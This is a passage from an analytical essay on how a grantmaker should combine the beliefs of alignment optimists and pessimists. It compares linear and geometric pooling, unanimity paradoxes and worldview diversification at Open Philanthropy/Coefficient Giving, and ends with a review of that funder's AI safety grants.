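Geometric pooling does not have this property. For example, one grant might do 1 unit of good if the difficulty is between 4 and 6 and nothing otherwise, while another does 0.157 units of good at every level. Each camp values both grants at 0.157, but under the geometric pool the first is worth 0.683 and the second 0.157. No formula based only on the camps' valuations could give the two grants different values, because those valuations are identical.

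### Four projects

The world is *easy* if the difficulty is below 4, *middling* if it is between 4 and 6, and *hard* if it is above 6. The funder can afford one of four projects, which all cost the same. The first improves human ratings and helps only in the easy world, the second builds oversight tools and helps only in the middling world, and the third develops theory and helps only in the hard world. Each of these three is worth 1 in its own world and 0 in the others, so its expected value is the probability of its world. The fourth is a broad project, such as training new researchers, and is worth 0.6 whatever the difficulty.

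| Project | Optimists | Pessimists | Linear pool | Geometric pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy world only | 0.84 | 0.001 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| Middling world only | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 | **0.68** |
| Hard world only | 0.001 | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| Broad | 0.60 | 0.60 | **0.60** | 0.60 |

The linear funder buys the broad project. The geometric funder buys the middling project, although each camp thinks there is an 84% chance that it will achieve nothing, and both would rather have the broad one. (Left to itself, each camp would buy the project for its own world.)

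The result depends on the numbers, including the weights. If the broad project's value were 0.7 instead of 0.6, both funders would fund it.

| Pessimists' weight | Linear funder buys | Geometric funder buys |
|---|---|---|
| Below 19% | Easy | Easy |
| 19–29% | Easy | Broad |
| 29–35% | Broad | Broad |
| 35–65% | Broad | Middling |
| 65–71% | Broad | Broad |
| 71–81% | Hard | Broad |
| Above 81% | Hard | Hard |

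A funder that uses geometric pooling overrides both camps only when it trusts them about equally, which is the natural starting point for a funder with no track records to compare.

Wrongly using the geometric pool loses more than wrongly using the linear pool. Choosing the middling project over the broad one loses 0.44 if the linear pool is right, whereas choosing the broad project loses only 0.08 if the geometric pool is right. A funder unsure which rule to use should choose the middling project only if it is more than 84% confident in the geometric pool.

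The geometric pool's sensitivity to very small probabilities can also change which grant the funder buys. If the funder asks only for the probabilities of the three worlds and pools them geometrically, the middling world gets 70%, about the same as before. Now suppose each camp gives the other's favourite world 1% instead of 0.13%, and gives the middling world 15%. The middling world's geometric pool drops to 45% and the funder switches to the broad project, while the linear pool hardly changes.

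The identity also holds for grants that could do harm. If the easy-world project also did 0.5 units of harm in the hard world, by making misaligned systems look safe, the optimists would still value it at 0.84, the pessimists at −0.42, and the linear pool at 0.21.

### When the camps agree for opposite reasons

The geometric funder buys a project that both camps rank below another. This violates what economists call the *Pareto principle*: if everyone in a group prefers one option to another, the group should too. The violation is less damning than it may seem, because people can agree on an action while disagreeing about everything that would justify it, and then their agreement is weak evidence that the action is right.

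*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives the example of two men who agree to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1, not fighting at 0 and dying at −5, so he prefers to fight if he is more than five-sixths (about 83%) sure of winning. Both are at least 85% sure, though they can't both be right. If the group averages their values, the duel is worth −2 whoever wins, so the group should prefer no duel whatever it believes about who will win.

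Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, calls this *spurious unanimity*. In his main example, an international organisation will pay for a bridge between a poor country and a rich neighbour if the poor country's people agree. Some of them expect the bridge to end their old way of life and would welcome that. The rest want to keep the old way of life and expect the bridge to leave it alone while adding a little convenience, so everyone is in favour. Mongin argues that the organisation should not base its case for funding the bridge on that agreement, though it might have reasons of its own to build it.

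The same thing could happen with alignment grants. Suppose a funder considers paying for a large public test of current oversight methods. The optimists are 80% sure the results will reassure developers, who will then speed up, and they value speeding up at 1 and slowing down at −1. The pessimists are 80% sure the results will alarm developers, who will then slow down, and they value slowing down at 1 and speeding up at −1. Each camp values the test at $0.8-0.2=0.6$. But if the funder averages beliefs and values separately, it gives each result a 50% probability and values both at zero, so the test is worth nothing.

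The averaging identity doesn't apply here because it assumes that everyone uses the same payoffs. Gilboa and colleagues cite Howard Raiffa, who noticed in 1968 that all of a decision maker's experts could prefer one option while their average probabilities and average values favoured another. Raiffa trusted the averages. The lesson for a funder is to ask the camps for their beliefs about facts and supply its own values. A funder that wanted developers to speed up if the methods work and slow down if they don't would have a good reason to buy the test.

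Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, propose counting unanimity only if some single belief could justify everyone's preference. No single belief justifies the duel for both men, or the public test for both camps. The camps' shared preference for the broad project over the middling one does count, because any belief that gives the middling world less than 60% probability justifies it, and both camps hold such a belief.

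### A theorem for averaging beliefs

Gilboa and colleagues keep a weaker version of the Pareto principle, which applies only to options for which everyone agrees on the probability of each outcome. If everyone is indifferent between two such options, the group must be too. They prove that a group satisfies this condition if and only if its probabilities are a weighted sum of the members' probabilities and its values are a weighted sum of their values. The theorem assumes that the group and all its members maximise expected value, and that any event can be split into smaller ones.

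The proof starts with an event that everyone considers 50% likely. Both camps put the probability that the difficulty is between 3 and 7 at almost exactly 50%. Suppose one grant pays if the difficulty is in that range and another pays the same amount if it isn't. Both camps are indifferent between the grants and agree on the probabilities, so the group must also be indifferent, and its probability must be 50%. The rest of the proof extends this to other probabilities and shows that the group's probability for an event has to be a weighted sum of the members' probabilities. The geometric pool fails at the first step because it gives the difficulty a 95% chance of being between 3 and 7, which makes the first grant worth about 21 times as much as the second.

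The theorem only requires the weights to add up to one, so some could be negative, and one camp could have all the weight. Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, state a related result that rules out negative weights. It covers choices with only two possible outcomes, such as success and failure, where everyone agrees which is better. If the group always respects unanimous preferences between such options, its beliefs must be an ordinary weighted average of its members' beliefs. Many grants fit this description, and the broad project does too if its 0.6 means a 60% chance of success in every world.

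Even agreement on probabilities can mislead, though. Mongin describes an urn that holds many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it and put it back, without seeing each other's. An observer asks each of them how likely it is that they drew an even number of white balls between them. If 5% of the balls are white, someone who drew a white ball will answer 5%, because the total is even only if the other person also drew white. If both answer 5%, then both drew white balls and the total is certainly even, but averaging their answers gives 5%.

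Pivato and Tchouante call this *complementary ignorance*, a term from earlier work by Mongin and Pivato, and consider it the most serious weakness of the condition that Gilboa and colleagues use. It could apply to the middling world. Both camps give that world a 16% probability, the optimists because they think the difficulty is probably lower and the pessimists because they think it is probably higher. If each camp had private evidence that ruled out the world the other thinks most likely, the geometric funder would be right to buy the middling project.

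Mongin also explains that the problem disappears if the two people hear each other's answers. Each then realises that the other must have drawn a white ball, and both change their minds. Since alignment experts mostly share their evidence already, this favours the broad project.

### Consistency over time

*Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich 2021) argues for geometric pooling. Dietrich adds the requirement that the group update its beliefs by Bayes' rule when everyone learns something new, and he requires the group to respect unanimous preferences only when its members share all their beliefs. He proves that, with three or more possible states of the world, the only continuous rules that meet these conditions average the members' values but pool their beliefs geometrically. The geometric funder can fund the middling project without breaking these conditions, because the two camps never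 share all their beliefs.

He reworks the duel to show what goes wrong with averaging beliefs. Either the first man is stronger, the second man is stronger, or the second man has a better weapon. The first man gives these possibilities probabilities of 85%, 5% and 10%, and the second gives them 15%, 15% and 70%. In this version the second man values losing at 0 instead of −5, so for the group the duel is worth 0.5 if the first man wins and −2 if the second does. If the group averages their beliefs, the duel's expected value is −0.75. Then both men learn that there is no better weapon.

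If the group averages its beliefs and then updates, the first man's chance of winning becomes 83% and the duel is worth 0.08, so the group prefers to fight. If each man updates first and the group then averages, that chance is 72% and the duel is worth −0.19, so the group prefers not to. The order of pooling and updating, which changed the funder's probabilities in the earlier experiment, can therefore also change what it funds. With geometric pooling, the duel is worth 0.01 in either order.

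Updating the weights removes the inconsistency here too. The first man gave the news a 90% probability and the second gave it 30%, so equal weights become 0.75 and 0.25, and the first man's chance of winning is 83% whether pooling or updating comes first. Dietrich notes that letting the weights depend on the members' current beliefs would not be enough. The weights here also depend on the probability each man gave the news, which his current beliefs don't reveal. A funder who records the camps' predictions can therefore update consistently and still never overrule both camps at once.

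### Grants that shift the odds

The four projects had fixed payoffs, but much alignment funding only slightly raises the chance that things go well. *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026), an essay by the research organisation Forethought, sets out the *hidden-difficulty model*, which can be used to estimate the value of such grants. The essay is about the chance that humanity achieves a very good future, but the model fits other problems too.

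The essay begins with a campaign to pass a bill in a city council. In one version, the council members are undecided and the campaigner thinks the bill has an even chance. In another, the mayor has already decided and most of the council will follow, but the campaigner doesn't know what the mayor decided, so the chance still looks even. Lobbying council members is much more promising in the first version.

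To make this precise, let $p$ be the objective chance of a good outcome, which the essay explains as the share of good outcomes among many near-identical copies of our world. The *log-odds* are $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. The model assumes that each unit of effort $E$ adds the same amount $\alpha$ to the log-odds, wherever they start. With $B$ for the starting log-odds,

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(B+\alpha E)}},\qquad \frac{dp}{dE}=\alpha\,p(1-p).$$

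Forethought calls the second quantity *movability*. It is highest when $p$ is 50%, where a unit of effort raises the chance by $0.25\alpha$. When $p$ is 5% or 95%, the same effort raises it by only $0.0475\alpha$.

If the funder is unsure of $p$, it needs the expected value of $p(1-p)$. Write $m$ for the mean of $p$. Since the mean of $p^2$ is the variance plus $m^2$,

$$E[p(1-p)]=m-E[p^2]=m-\big(\mathrm{Var}(p)+m^2\big)=m(1-m)-\mathrm{Var}(p).$$

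For a given mean, more disagreement about $p$ always lowers expected movability, which falls to zero if the funder is sure that $p$ is either 0 or 1.

Suppose the pessimists put the chance of success at 5% and the optimists put it at 95%. Pooling the odds geometrically with equal weights gives 50%, and a funder who puts that into $p(1-p)$ gets 0.25. But both camps' own probabilities give 0.0475, so the funder would overestimate the grant's value more than fivefold. The identity gives the correct figure: the mean of $p$ is 0.5 and its variance is $0.45^2=0.2025$, so the expected value is $0.25-0.2025=0.0475$. Pooling the probabilities linearly before applying the formula would produce the same error, because the identity averages the grant's value under each camp's probability, not the probabilities themselves.

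| The camps' chances of success | $p(1-p)$ at the pooled chance of 50% | Average of the camps' $p(1-p)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 40% and 60% | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| 20% and 80% | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 5% and 95% | 0.25 | 0.0475 |
| 1% and 99% | 0.25 | 0.0099 |

The gap between the two pools shrinks if the camps are less sure. Suppose each extra level of difficulty multiplies the odds of failure by about 4.4, so that the chance of success $p$ is 95% at level 3, 50% at level 5 and 5% at level 7. The expected $p(1-p)$ over each camp's whole curve is then 0.073, because each camp gives some probability to levels nearer the middle. The linear pool also gives 0.073, while the geometric pool gives 0.178, about 2.4 times as much.

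A similar mistake is easy to make with the importance, tractability and neglectedness scores that many funders use. *Tractability* is the share of the remaining problem that a given percentage increase in effort would solve. In the hidden-difficulty model, it is proportional to $p$, and the remaining problem is $1-p$. The optimists score alignment 0.95 for tractability and 0.05 for the size of the remaining problem, and the pessimists do the reverse. A funder who averages each score across the camps and then multiplies gets $0.5\times0.5=0.25$ again, but multiplying each camp's scores before averaging gives 0.0475.

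Forethought used the model to compare work on humanity's survival with work on its flourishing. Allowing for wide uncertainty about whether humanity will flourish cut the expected movability of flourishing by about 60%. The cut for survival was smaller, so the estimated value of survival work roughly doubled relative to flourishing work. Forethought considers a factor of two small given how much else is uncertain, and warns against drawing big conclusions from the model.

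### When effort moves the odds by different amounts

The formula's most doubtful assumption here is that $\alpha$ doesn't depend on $p$. Camps that disagree about the difficulty of alignment are likely to disagree about how much money would help. If $\alpha$ varies with $p$, it can't be taken outside the average, and the funder has to work out each camp's $\alpha\,p(1-p)$ separately.

Someone who gives alignment a low chance of success can still believe that money would help. If $\alpha$ is the same for both groups, pessimists at 5% and optimists at 95% value a unit of effort equally, at 0.0475 when $\alpha$ is 1. Suppose the optimists' $\alpha$ stays at 1. If the pessimists think that money can't change the odds, their $\alpha$ is zero and the average value falls to 0.024. If they think that the neglected work they favour would move the log-odds five times as far, the average rises to 0.14.

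If the funder pooled the camps' values of $\alpha$ geometrically, a camp that said zero would again have a veto. With linear pooling, pessimists who think that no grant would help don't affect the ranking, because they add zero to the value of each grant. Even if they have 90% of the weight, the optimists alone decide which grant comes first. The pessimists' weight does make alignment grants look worse compared with other uses of the money, since it shrinks the value of each one to a tenth of what the optimists think. Few real pessimists think that no grant would help. Those who consider research futile but think that governments could stop the building of superintelligence would rank policy grants far above research.

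The formula also applies only to small amounts of effort. A programme large enough to add 2 to the log-odds would raise a 5% chance to 28% and a 95% chance to 99.3%, an average gain of 14 percentage points. The gain at the pooled even odds would be 38 points, which overstates the average gain by a factor of 2.8, compared with 5.3 for small efforts. Most of the average gain comes from the case where the pessimists are right.

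In Olah's illustration, the chance of success rises from 20% to 30%. The same increase in log-odds would raise a 5% chance by 3.3 percentage points and a 95% chance by 2.0. Under this model, then, the money has a third to a fifth as much effect in the other worlds, rather than almost none.

A pessimist's 5%, like the survey respondents' single numbers, may also reflect a belief that the outcome is nearly settled one way or the other, so that effort achieves almost nothing. Unless the funder asks each camp for the reasoning behind its number, 0.0475 is therefore only an upper limit on the effect of effort that the number implies.

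A grant's value may also depend on more than how much it raises the chance of alignment. Suppose that a good outcome needs both aligned AI and competent governments, and that the chance of competent governments is equally likely to be 90% or 10%. One grant raises the chance of alignment by 10 points, but only in the 90% case. Another raises it by 15 points, but only in the 10% case. The second grant adds more to the expected chance of alignment (7.5 points versus 5), but the first adds more to the chance of a good outcome (4.5 points versus 0.75). Forethought's rule of thumb for such cases is to act as if the other factor, here government competence, will probably turn out well.

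A funder can skip the formula and ask each camp how much a particular grant would raise the chance of a good outcome, and why. Under linear pooling, the grant's value is the weighted average of the answers, whatever each camp assumes about $\alpha$. The reasons show whether the camps mean the same thing by "a good outcome".

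## Why does Open Philanthropy divide its money among worldviews?

A funder can average different camps' estimates of the chance of a good outcome only if the camps agree on what a good outcome is. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, often has to choose between causes whose supporters disagree about that. For example, people disagree about whether freeing hens from cages does a great deal of good or almost none, and further research may never settle the question. Since 2016, Open Philanthropy has practised *worldview diversification*, dividing its budget among several worldviews instead of backing only the one that looks best.

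### What counts as a worldview

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and used to run it, defines a worldview in *Worldview Diversification* (2016) as a set of highly debatable beliefs, perhaps impossible to evaluate, that favour a certain kind of giving. His definition covers uncertainty about facts, morality and method (including how to handle uncertainty itself). The two alignment camps' beliefs arguably qualify as worldviews, since they are debatable and favour different grants. But his examples are much broader, such as helping the world's poor, helping farm animals and preventing global catastrophes.

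He compares malaria nets with campaigns against battery cages. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, estimated that its top charity saved a year of life for about $100. Open Philanthropy estimated that campaigns aimed at companies spared more than 200 hens from cages for each dollar. If each hen gains two years of life that are 25% better, a dollar buys the equivalent of $200\times2\times0.25=100$ hen-years, or one cent per hen-year.

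If a year of a hen's life counts as much as a year of a human's, the campaigns do 10,000 times as much good per dollar as the nets. If it counts a hundredth as much, they do 100 times as much good, and if hens don't matter, they do none. The two causes do about equal good per dollar only if the value of a hen falls in a narrow range, which Karnofsky thinks is unlikely.

### The case for backing the best bet

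A *risk-neutral* giver cares only about the expected amount of good and doesn't mind a high chance of achieving nothing. Such a giver would object to dividing money among worldviews. If one worldview's grants would do 10,000 times as much good as the others' if that worldview is right, then even a 1% chance that it is right makes them 100 times better in expectation, so they should get all the money.

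Karnofsky accepts most of this. He says Open Philanthropy aims to be risk-neutral, because doing no good is not as bad for a foundation as bankruptcy is for an investor. But he replies that returns diminish. For a cause such as farm animal welfare or AI risk, he guessed that tens of millions of dollars a year would pay for the best opportunities, and that beyond this point ten times as much money would do only about twice as much good.

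Suppose there are ten worldviews, one is five times as good as each of the others, and spending ten times as much on a worldview only doubles the good it does. Let $X$ be the good that a tenth of the budget does under an ordinary worldview. Spending everything on the best worldview does $2\times5X=10X$. Dividing the money evenly does $5X+9X=14X$, which is 40% more.

The even split beats the single bet as long as the best worldview is less than nine times as good as the others, but it isn't the ideal split. If Karnofsky's rate of diminishing returns holds at every scale, the good done grows roughly as the budget raised to the power 0.3. The best worldview should then get ten times as much as each of the others, or 53% of the money, which raises the total to about $15.7X$. If one worldview looks 100 times as good as the rest, it should get about 99% by the same calculation.

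Karnofsky concedes that a gap of several orders of magnitude in expected value probably outweighs diminishing returns. He doubts that the gaps are so large, because he doesn't fully trust how people model expected value, and he tends to think of the plausible worldviews as roughly comparable. He also finds this kind of uncertainty hard to model formally. But his own figures for hens make it look unlikely that the worldviews are roughly comparable, so diminishing returns alone can't explain why a risk-neutral funder would split its money between hens and malaria nets.

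### An agreement made in ignorance

Another of Karnofsky's arguments doesn't require comparing the worldviews. He imagines people with different values making an agreement before any of them knows who will be rich, a setup that philosophers call a *veil of ignorance* and associate with John Rawls. They might agree that anyone who ends up with far more money than the others will put some of it into everyone's favourite causes, up to the point of diminishing returns.

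With ten people, each person can expect much more good for their own cause under the agreement. Without it, each has a one in ten chance of getting the fortune and doing $2X$ of good for their cause, so they expect $0.2X$ if nobody else supports that cause. With the agreement, each cause gets a tenth of the fortune and $X$ of good, whoever gets the money. The person who gets it gives up half of the good they could have done for their own cause, and everyone else gains. Here too the argument depends on diminishing returns. If ten times the money did ten times the good, each person would expect $X$ either way.

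Karnofsky also gives practical reasons. A funder that has hired staff and built up knowledge in several fields can move money quickly if it changes its mind, an advantage he calls *option value*. He had recently changed his mind on three important issues. Working on several causes also makes the funder useful to donors with different views and helps it learn from its record. A single long-shot bet will probably fail even if it was sensible, but ten failures out of ten would be some evidence of bad judgement.

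He thought dividing money among worldviews made no sense for an individual who gives $100 or even $100,000 a year, or for anyone highly confident that one cause is far better than the rest.

### Buckets of money

Karnofsky's essay didn't explain how much money each worldview should get, but early in 2018 Open Philanthropy published a tentative answer. It would divide its capital into "buckets", and the staff in charge of each would judge grants by that bucket's standard. Three worldviews mattered most: one focused on the long-term future, one on helping people alive now or soon, and one that also gave serious weight to animals over the same short period.

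The alternative, which the update calls the "default approach", was to measure every grant in the same unit. The staff expected this to put nearly all the money behind one worldview, and they also saw a technical problem with it. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 50% chance that a chicken matters 1% as much as a human and a 50% chance that it doesn't matter at all. Measured in human lives improved, a chicken is worth 0.5% of a human on average, so helping 300,000 chickens is better than helping 1,000 people.

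If the unit is instead a chicken's life improved, a human is worth 100 chickens on the first view and an astronomical number, say a billion, on the second. The average is about 500 million, so one person outweighs all 300,000 chickens. The probabilities are the same in both calculations, so the answer reverses only because the unit changed. Open Philanthropy found the first method more intuitive but had no clear principle for choosing it. Moral views that have no agreed common unit are called *incommensurable*.

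The staff also disliked passing up rare opportunities. In their hypothetical case, cage reforms do as much good per dollar as adding 5 years of human life, while ordinary health grants add one year per $500. A treatment for a rare disease is then found that would add 2 million years of life for $1 million. Per dollar, it does 1,000 times as much good as an ordinary health grant but only 40% as much as the cage reforms. A funder who always followed the single measure would turn it down, but the staff had a strong intuition that it should be funded.

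The simplest remedy was to give each worldview an equal bucket, which the update itself describes as blunt and unprincipled. It proposes several adjustments:

- More money should go to worldviews that the funder finds more credible.
- A worldview should get more if more is at stake. If the funder is 80% confident in one worldview and 20% in another whose grants would be 1,000 times as good, expected value favours the second by 250 to 1. The staff expected to compromise between that and the 80–20 split.
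- People who hold different worldviews might make deals. For example, they could agree that long-term causes get extra money if the risk of civilisation collapsing within a century turns out to be above some level, and near-term causes get extra if it falls below another.

Interested staff members would each write down how they would divide the money, discuss their differences and perhaps record the median for each bucket. The donors would make the final decision. This process would combine the staff's opinions about budgets without merging the beliefs behind the different buckets.

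The update predicted that long-term causes would get at least half of all available capital. About 10% would go to "straightforward charity", mainly GiveWell's recommendations, and policy and scientific research would each get at least $50 million a year, partly for practical reasons. But the staff weren't satisfied with the framework, and Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019* says they still had to sharpen their thinking about worldviews before increasing their annual giving much further.

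### Four worldviews today

Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* page, which sets out the current policy, lists four worldviews. Global Health and Wellbeing favours measurable gains, often for very poor people. Animal-Inclusive extends concern to other species, and Scientific and Technological Progress emphasises discoveries that build on one another. Global Catastrophic Risk focuses on preventing unlikely events that could do extraordinary harm. In 2018 scientific research had its own funding mostly for practical reasons, but it now counts as a worldview.

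In 2016, Karnofsky began with expected value and raised the complication that different worldviews' values might not be comparable. Coefficient Giving now considers moral disagreement the most compelling reason to diversify. It argues that people with different worldviews disagree about what kinds of things matter, as well as how much, and that more information can't settle this. So it generally divides money according to how credible it finds each worldview, without trying to convert their results into one unit.

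Coefficient Giving agrees with risk-neutral givers that a philanthropist can take bigger risks than an investor, and that someone who knew which worldview was best should put everything behind it. But it thinks that choosing the worldview with the highest expected value requires a common scale, which may not exist. It calls this view controversial, and accepts that dividing its money will fail to maximise good by any single standard. A risk-neutral giver who is willing to pick a scale can therefore reject the policy without making a logical error. Coefficient Giving also doesn't claim to have a precise formula for how much each worldview should get.

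AI safety falls within the Global Catastrophic Risk worldview. The published policy therefore helps determine how much money goes to preventing catastrophes, but it doesn't divide that money between the view that alignment is easy and the view that it is hard.

### Sempere's exchange rates

Nuño Sempere's *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* (2023) shows that fixed budgets can waste money. It analyses a simple scheme in which each cause gets the same sum every year. Sempere thought Open Philanthropy's scheme was similar in spirit but probably more sophisticated. In his example, one cause produces "greens" and the other "reds". Suppose every grant costs $1 million. The first year's figures below are Sempere's, and the second year's are made up to match his description of a year in which green opportunities get worse and red ones get better.

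| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Worst green grant funded | 10 greens | 4 greens |
| Best green grant turned down | 5 greens | 2 greens |
| Worst red grant funded | 3 reds | 6 reds |
| Best red grant turned down | 2 reds | 5 reds |
| Implied value of one green | 0.2 to 0.6 reds | 1.25 to 3 reds |

In the first year the funder bought 10 greens when the same money could have bought 2 reds, so it must value a green at at least 0.2 reds. It also bought 3 reds when it could have bought 5 greens, so it must value a green at no more than 0.6 reds. The same reasoning for the second year gives a range of 1.25 to 3 reds, so no single value fits both years.

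The funder could have had more of both for the same money by moving $1 million from red to green in the first year and $1 million from green to red in the second. The first move would have gained 5 greens and lost 3 reds, and the second would have gained 5 reds and lost 4 greens. In total, the funder would have had one more green and two more reds.

Sempere considered letting the supporters of each cause trade budgets, but disliked that the exchange rate would depend on who bargained hardest. He preferred that the funder estimate how much it values each kind of good, then spend so that the last dollar does the same amount of good in every cause and every year. He admitted that such estimates were very rudimentary for speculative long-term work. He thought better ones would cost less than $10 million, which is small for a foundation with billions.

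Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, replied under Sempere's post that the waste comes from fixing the yearly budgets and would arise even within one worldview. Each worldview's managers could save money or borrow from their own future budgets. In the example, the green managers would spend $1 million of their second-year money in the first year, gaining 5 greens and losing 4. The red managers would hold back $1 million, losing 3 reds and gaining 5. The net gain is the same one green and two reds, without anyone having to decide how many reds a green is worth.

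Open Philanthropy's 2018 plan already allowed for some of this, since it compared each grant with the last dollar that the same bucket would otherwise spend, now or later. But the plan also aimed to keep yearly budgets fairly stable, which limits how much money can move. Sempere called Ngo's reply a good point but still objected to exchange rates that change. He found it inelegant for a funder to value a salmon at 0.01% of a human in one situation and 10% in another.

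Sempere offered an extreme case in which a single koala is the only animal left in the world, and the funder spends its whole animal budget on it. A commenter, MichaelStJules, answered that this happens only if the funder sets its budgets by cause, because someone with an animal-inclusive worldview also cares about people and would spend the money on them. Sempere conceded the point. MichaelStJules also argued that Sempere's remedy assumes a common scale of value, which is what is in dispute. Sempere replied that Open Philanthropy's money came from one person, who could reflect on how much he valued each outcome.

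Karthik Tadepalli objected that it would be hard to keep any organisation running if the animal welfare budget swung from $100 million to $20 million and then to $300 million. Sempere suggested adjusting the budgets every few years, which would give up some of the gains in exchange for stability.

Borrowing between worldviews is risky. Ngo imagined the people in charge of AI risk becoming more alarmed every year and repeatedly borrowing from the farm animal budget, promising to repay it when they calm down, even though the separate budgets were supposed to protect farm animals in case they were completely wrong. He suggested that borrowers first make concrete predictions about what would make them more or less alarmed. Alignment camps that recorded their predictions in order to update the weight each camp gets would already have this safeguard.

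### Which reasons apply to alignment

The moral argument for diversification doesn't apply to the two alignment camps, at least as this example defines them, because both want the same outcome and disagree only about how hard it is to reach. If the optimists value a grant at 0.84 and the pessimists at 0.001, both numbers are in the same unit, so changing the unit can't reverse a comparison between two grants as it did with the chickens.

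In a footnote to its 2018 update, Open Philanthropy noted that some people might give animals no weight because they believe animals aren't conscious in a way that matters. It treated that as an empirical view and said that the default approach, expected value on a common scale, would be appropriate for handling uncertainty about it. Alignment difficulty is also an empirical question.

The veil of ignorance doesn't help much either. People with different values have a reason to insure one another's causes, but people who want the same outcome, and don't yet know which camp they will join, would agree to spend the money wherever the evidence suggests it will do the most good. They might divide it, but only if they thought that would do more good.

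Alignment experts disagree about some values. Someone who would accept a ten-year delay to AI for a small cut in risk weighs the benefits of AI differently from someone who wouldn't, and that difference is partly moral. They also disagree about method, specifically how much the behaviour of present models counts as evidence. The 2018 update warns that a funder begs the question if it uses speculative probabilities to judge a worldview whose holders distrust such probabilities. A pooled distribution over alignment difficulty has the same weakness for anyone who rejects the numbers behind it. But the experts' methods lead to different predictions about upcoming models, so a funder can partly test the methods, which it can't do with a moral view about chickens.

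Diminishing returns are a reason to divide the money, and that reason applies fully here. In the earlier example, the optimists and pessimists chose between four projects that cost the same, and a funder using the linear pool chose the broad one. Suppose instead that the funder can divide its money, the projects' benefits add up, and each type of project has Karnofsky's returns, where ten times the money does twice the good. Under the linear pool, the best division gives about 42% to the broad project, 26% each to the easy-world and hard-world projects, and 6% to the middling one. This does about 1.09 units of good, compared with 0.60 if all the money goes to the broad project.

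This funder has diversified using a single merged belief, without giving any camp its own budget. Diminishing returns are therefore a reason to fund several kinds of alignment work, but they don't show that each camp should control a share of the money.

Option value applies too. Suppose theoretical research would be needed in a hard world, and a funder who neglects the field now will later get only half as much for its money. Keeping a small group of theorists at work costs 5% of the budget. If evidence shows which world is real before the funder spends the rest, the funder who paid for the theorists has 95% of full value in either case. The one who didn't has full value in an easier world and half in a hard one. With $p$ for the chance of a hard world, paying is better when

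$$0.95>1-0.5p,\quad\text{or}\quad p>0.1.$$

The probability of a hard world is 84% according to the pessimists, 42% in the linear pool and 16% in the geometric pool. A funder using any of these figures would pay, while one using the optimists' figure would not. The calculation assumes that the evidence comes early enough to act on. If it comes as late as Anthropic has warned it might, the funder would have to spend much more than 5% on theory before knowing whether the world is hard.

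Karnofsky's point about learning from a track record is weaker for alignment grants. Ten of them may succeed or fail together, because they all depend on how hard alignment is.

### How the money is divided within AI safety

Coefficient Giving has increased its spending on AI safety very quickly. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026) gives the totals.

| Year | Technical AI safety, security and building up the field | Biosecurity |
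|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million |
| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million |
| 2026 | On track for over $1 billion | Over $150 million so far |

Open Philanthropy committed $352 million to AI safety in August 2026, slightly more than in all of 2025. It expects transformative AI to arrive sooner than it previously thought, and it wants organisations to grow now so that they can use new donations well later.

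For comparison, GiveWell reports that the funder set aside $175 million in 2026 for GiveWell's recommended charities. The balance used to be different, with global health receiving the largest share of the more than $4 billion that Tuna and Moskovitz had given away by late 2025, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*. The long-term causes therefore hadn't yet received the majority predicted in the 2018 update, though that prediction was about all the money the funder would eventually have.

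The funder has promised future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes malaria nets, according to the charity's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). This resembles the deals between worldviews that the staff imagined in 2018, since one cause gains if another cause's investments do well.

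Within AI safety, Coefficient Giving says it organises most of its teams by theme and that together they hedge across different dates for the arrival of transformative AI. A separate team, which Claire Zabel started in 2025, plans for the possibility that it arrives within a few years. These are hedges about timing, and the September post doesn't describe any division of the money by alignment difficulty. A 2025 call for technical proposals offered about $40 million across 21 research areas, according to Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving*. That call was also organised by topic, so researchers could work on the same areas whether they thought alignment was hard or easy.

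Some of the largest grants would matter at different levels of alignment difficulty. The funder approved $160 million, its largest AI safety grant so far, for Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that will do rigorous alignment research. That grant is nearly as large as the 2024 total. The funder's staff also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which works partly on *AI control*, ways to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned. Control is most useful if alignment is about as hard as the pessimists expect.

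The funder also gave an initial $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety, which might help most if alignment needs new theory. It recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress and would be useful at almost any level of difficulty. The funder explains its choices by urgency and by its confidence in the people involved, so although the grants look like a spread of bets, one can't tell from the sums how much weight it gives to each camp.

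Nobody outside the grantmaking teams now seems to have the job of comparing these bets. In 2025 the funder wound down a team that had helped set priorities across catastrophic risks. The team's former leader said in a forum reply that it had never really found its role. The programme teams had broad responsibilities and knew their own fields better, so the central team ended up supporting their projects and trying to improve how they evaluated grants. A team that investigated worldviews also closed that year after its members left for other jobs. The former leader said that little dedicated research capacity remained on the catastrophic-risk side, though grantmaking there overlaps with research.

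The programme teams also decide faster than before. The funder approved Tsimerman's grant 12 days after the first conversation. Staff time is now the main limit on how much the funder can do. A typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it, so those two people's beliefs about alignment difficulty can affect a grant more than any distribution the organisation as a whole might hold.

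## Should money follow the pooled belief, or should each camp get its own budget?

Suppose a funder has set aside money for alignment and gives the optimists and the pessimists a weight of one half each. It still has to turn those weights into grants. Under *pooled allocation*, it merges the beliefs and then chooses:

1. Each camp states its credence distribution over alignment difficulty.
2. The funder averages the distributions, using the weights.
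3. It works out each project's expected value under the merged distribution.
4. It moves money between projects until the last dollar does the same expected good in each.

With *separate budgets*, the funder divides the money and leaves the beliefs alone:

1. Each camp receives a share of the money equal to its weight.
2. It works out each project's expected value under its own distribution.
3. It spends its share so that the last dollar does as much good, by its own estimate, in every project it funds.
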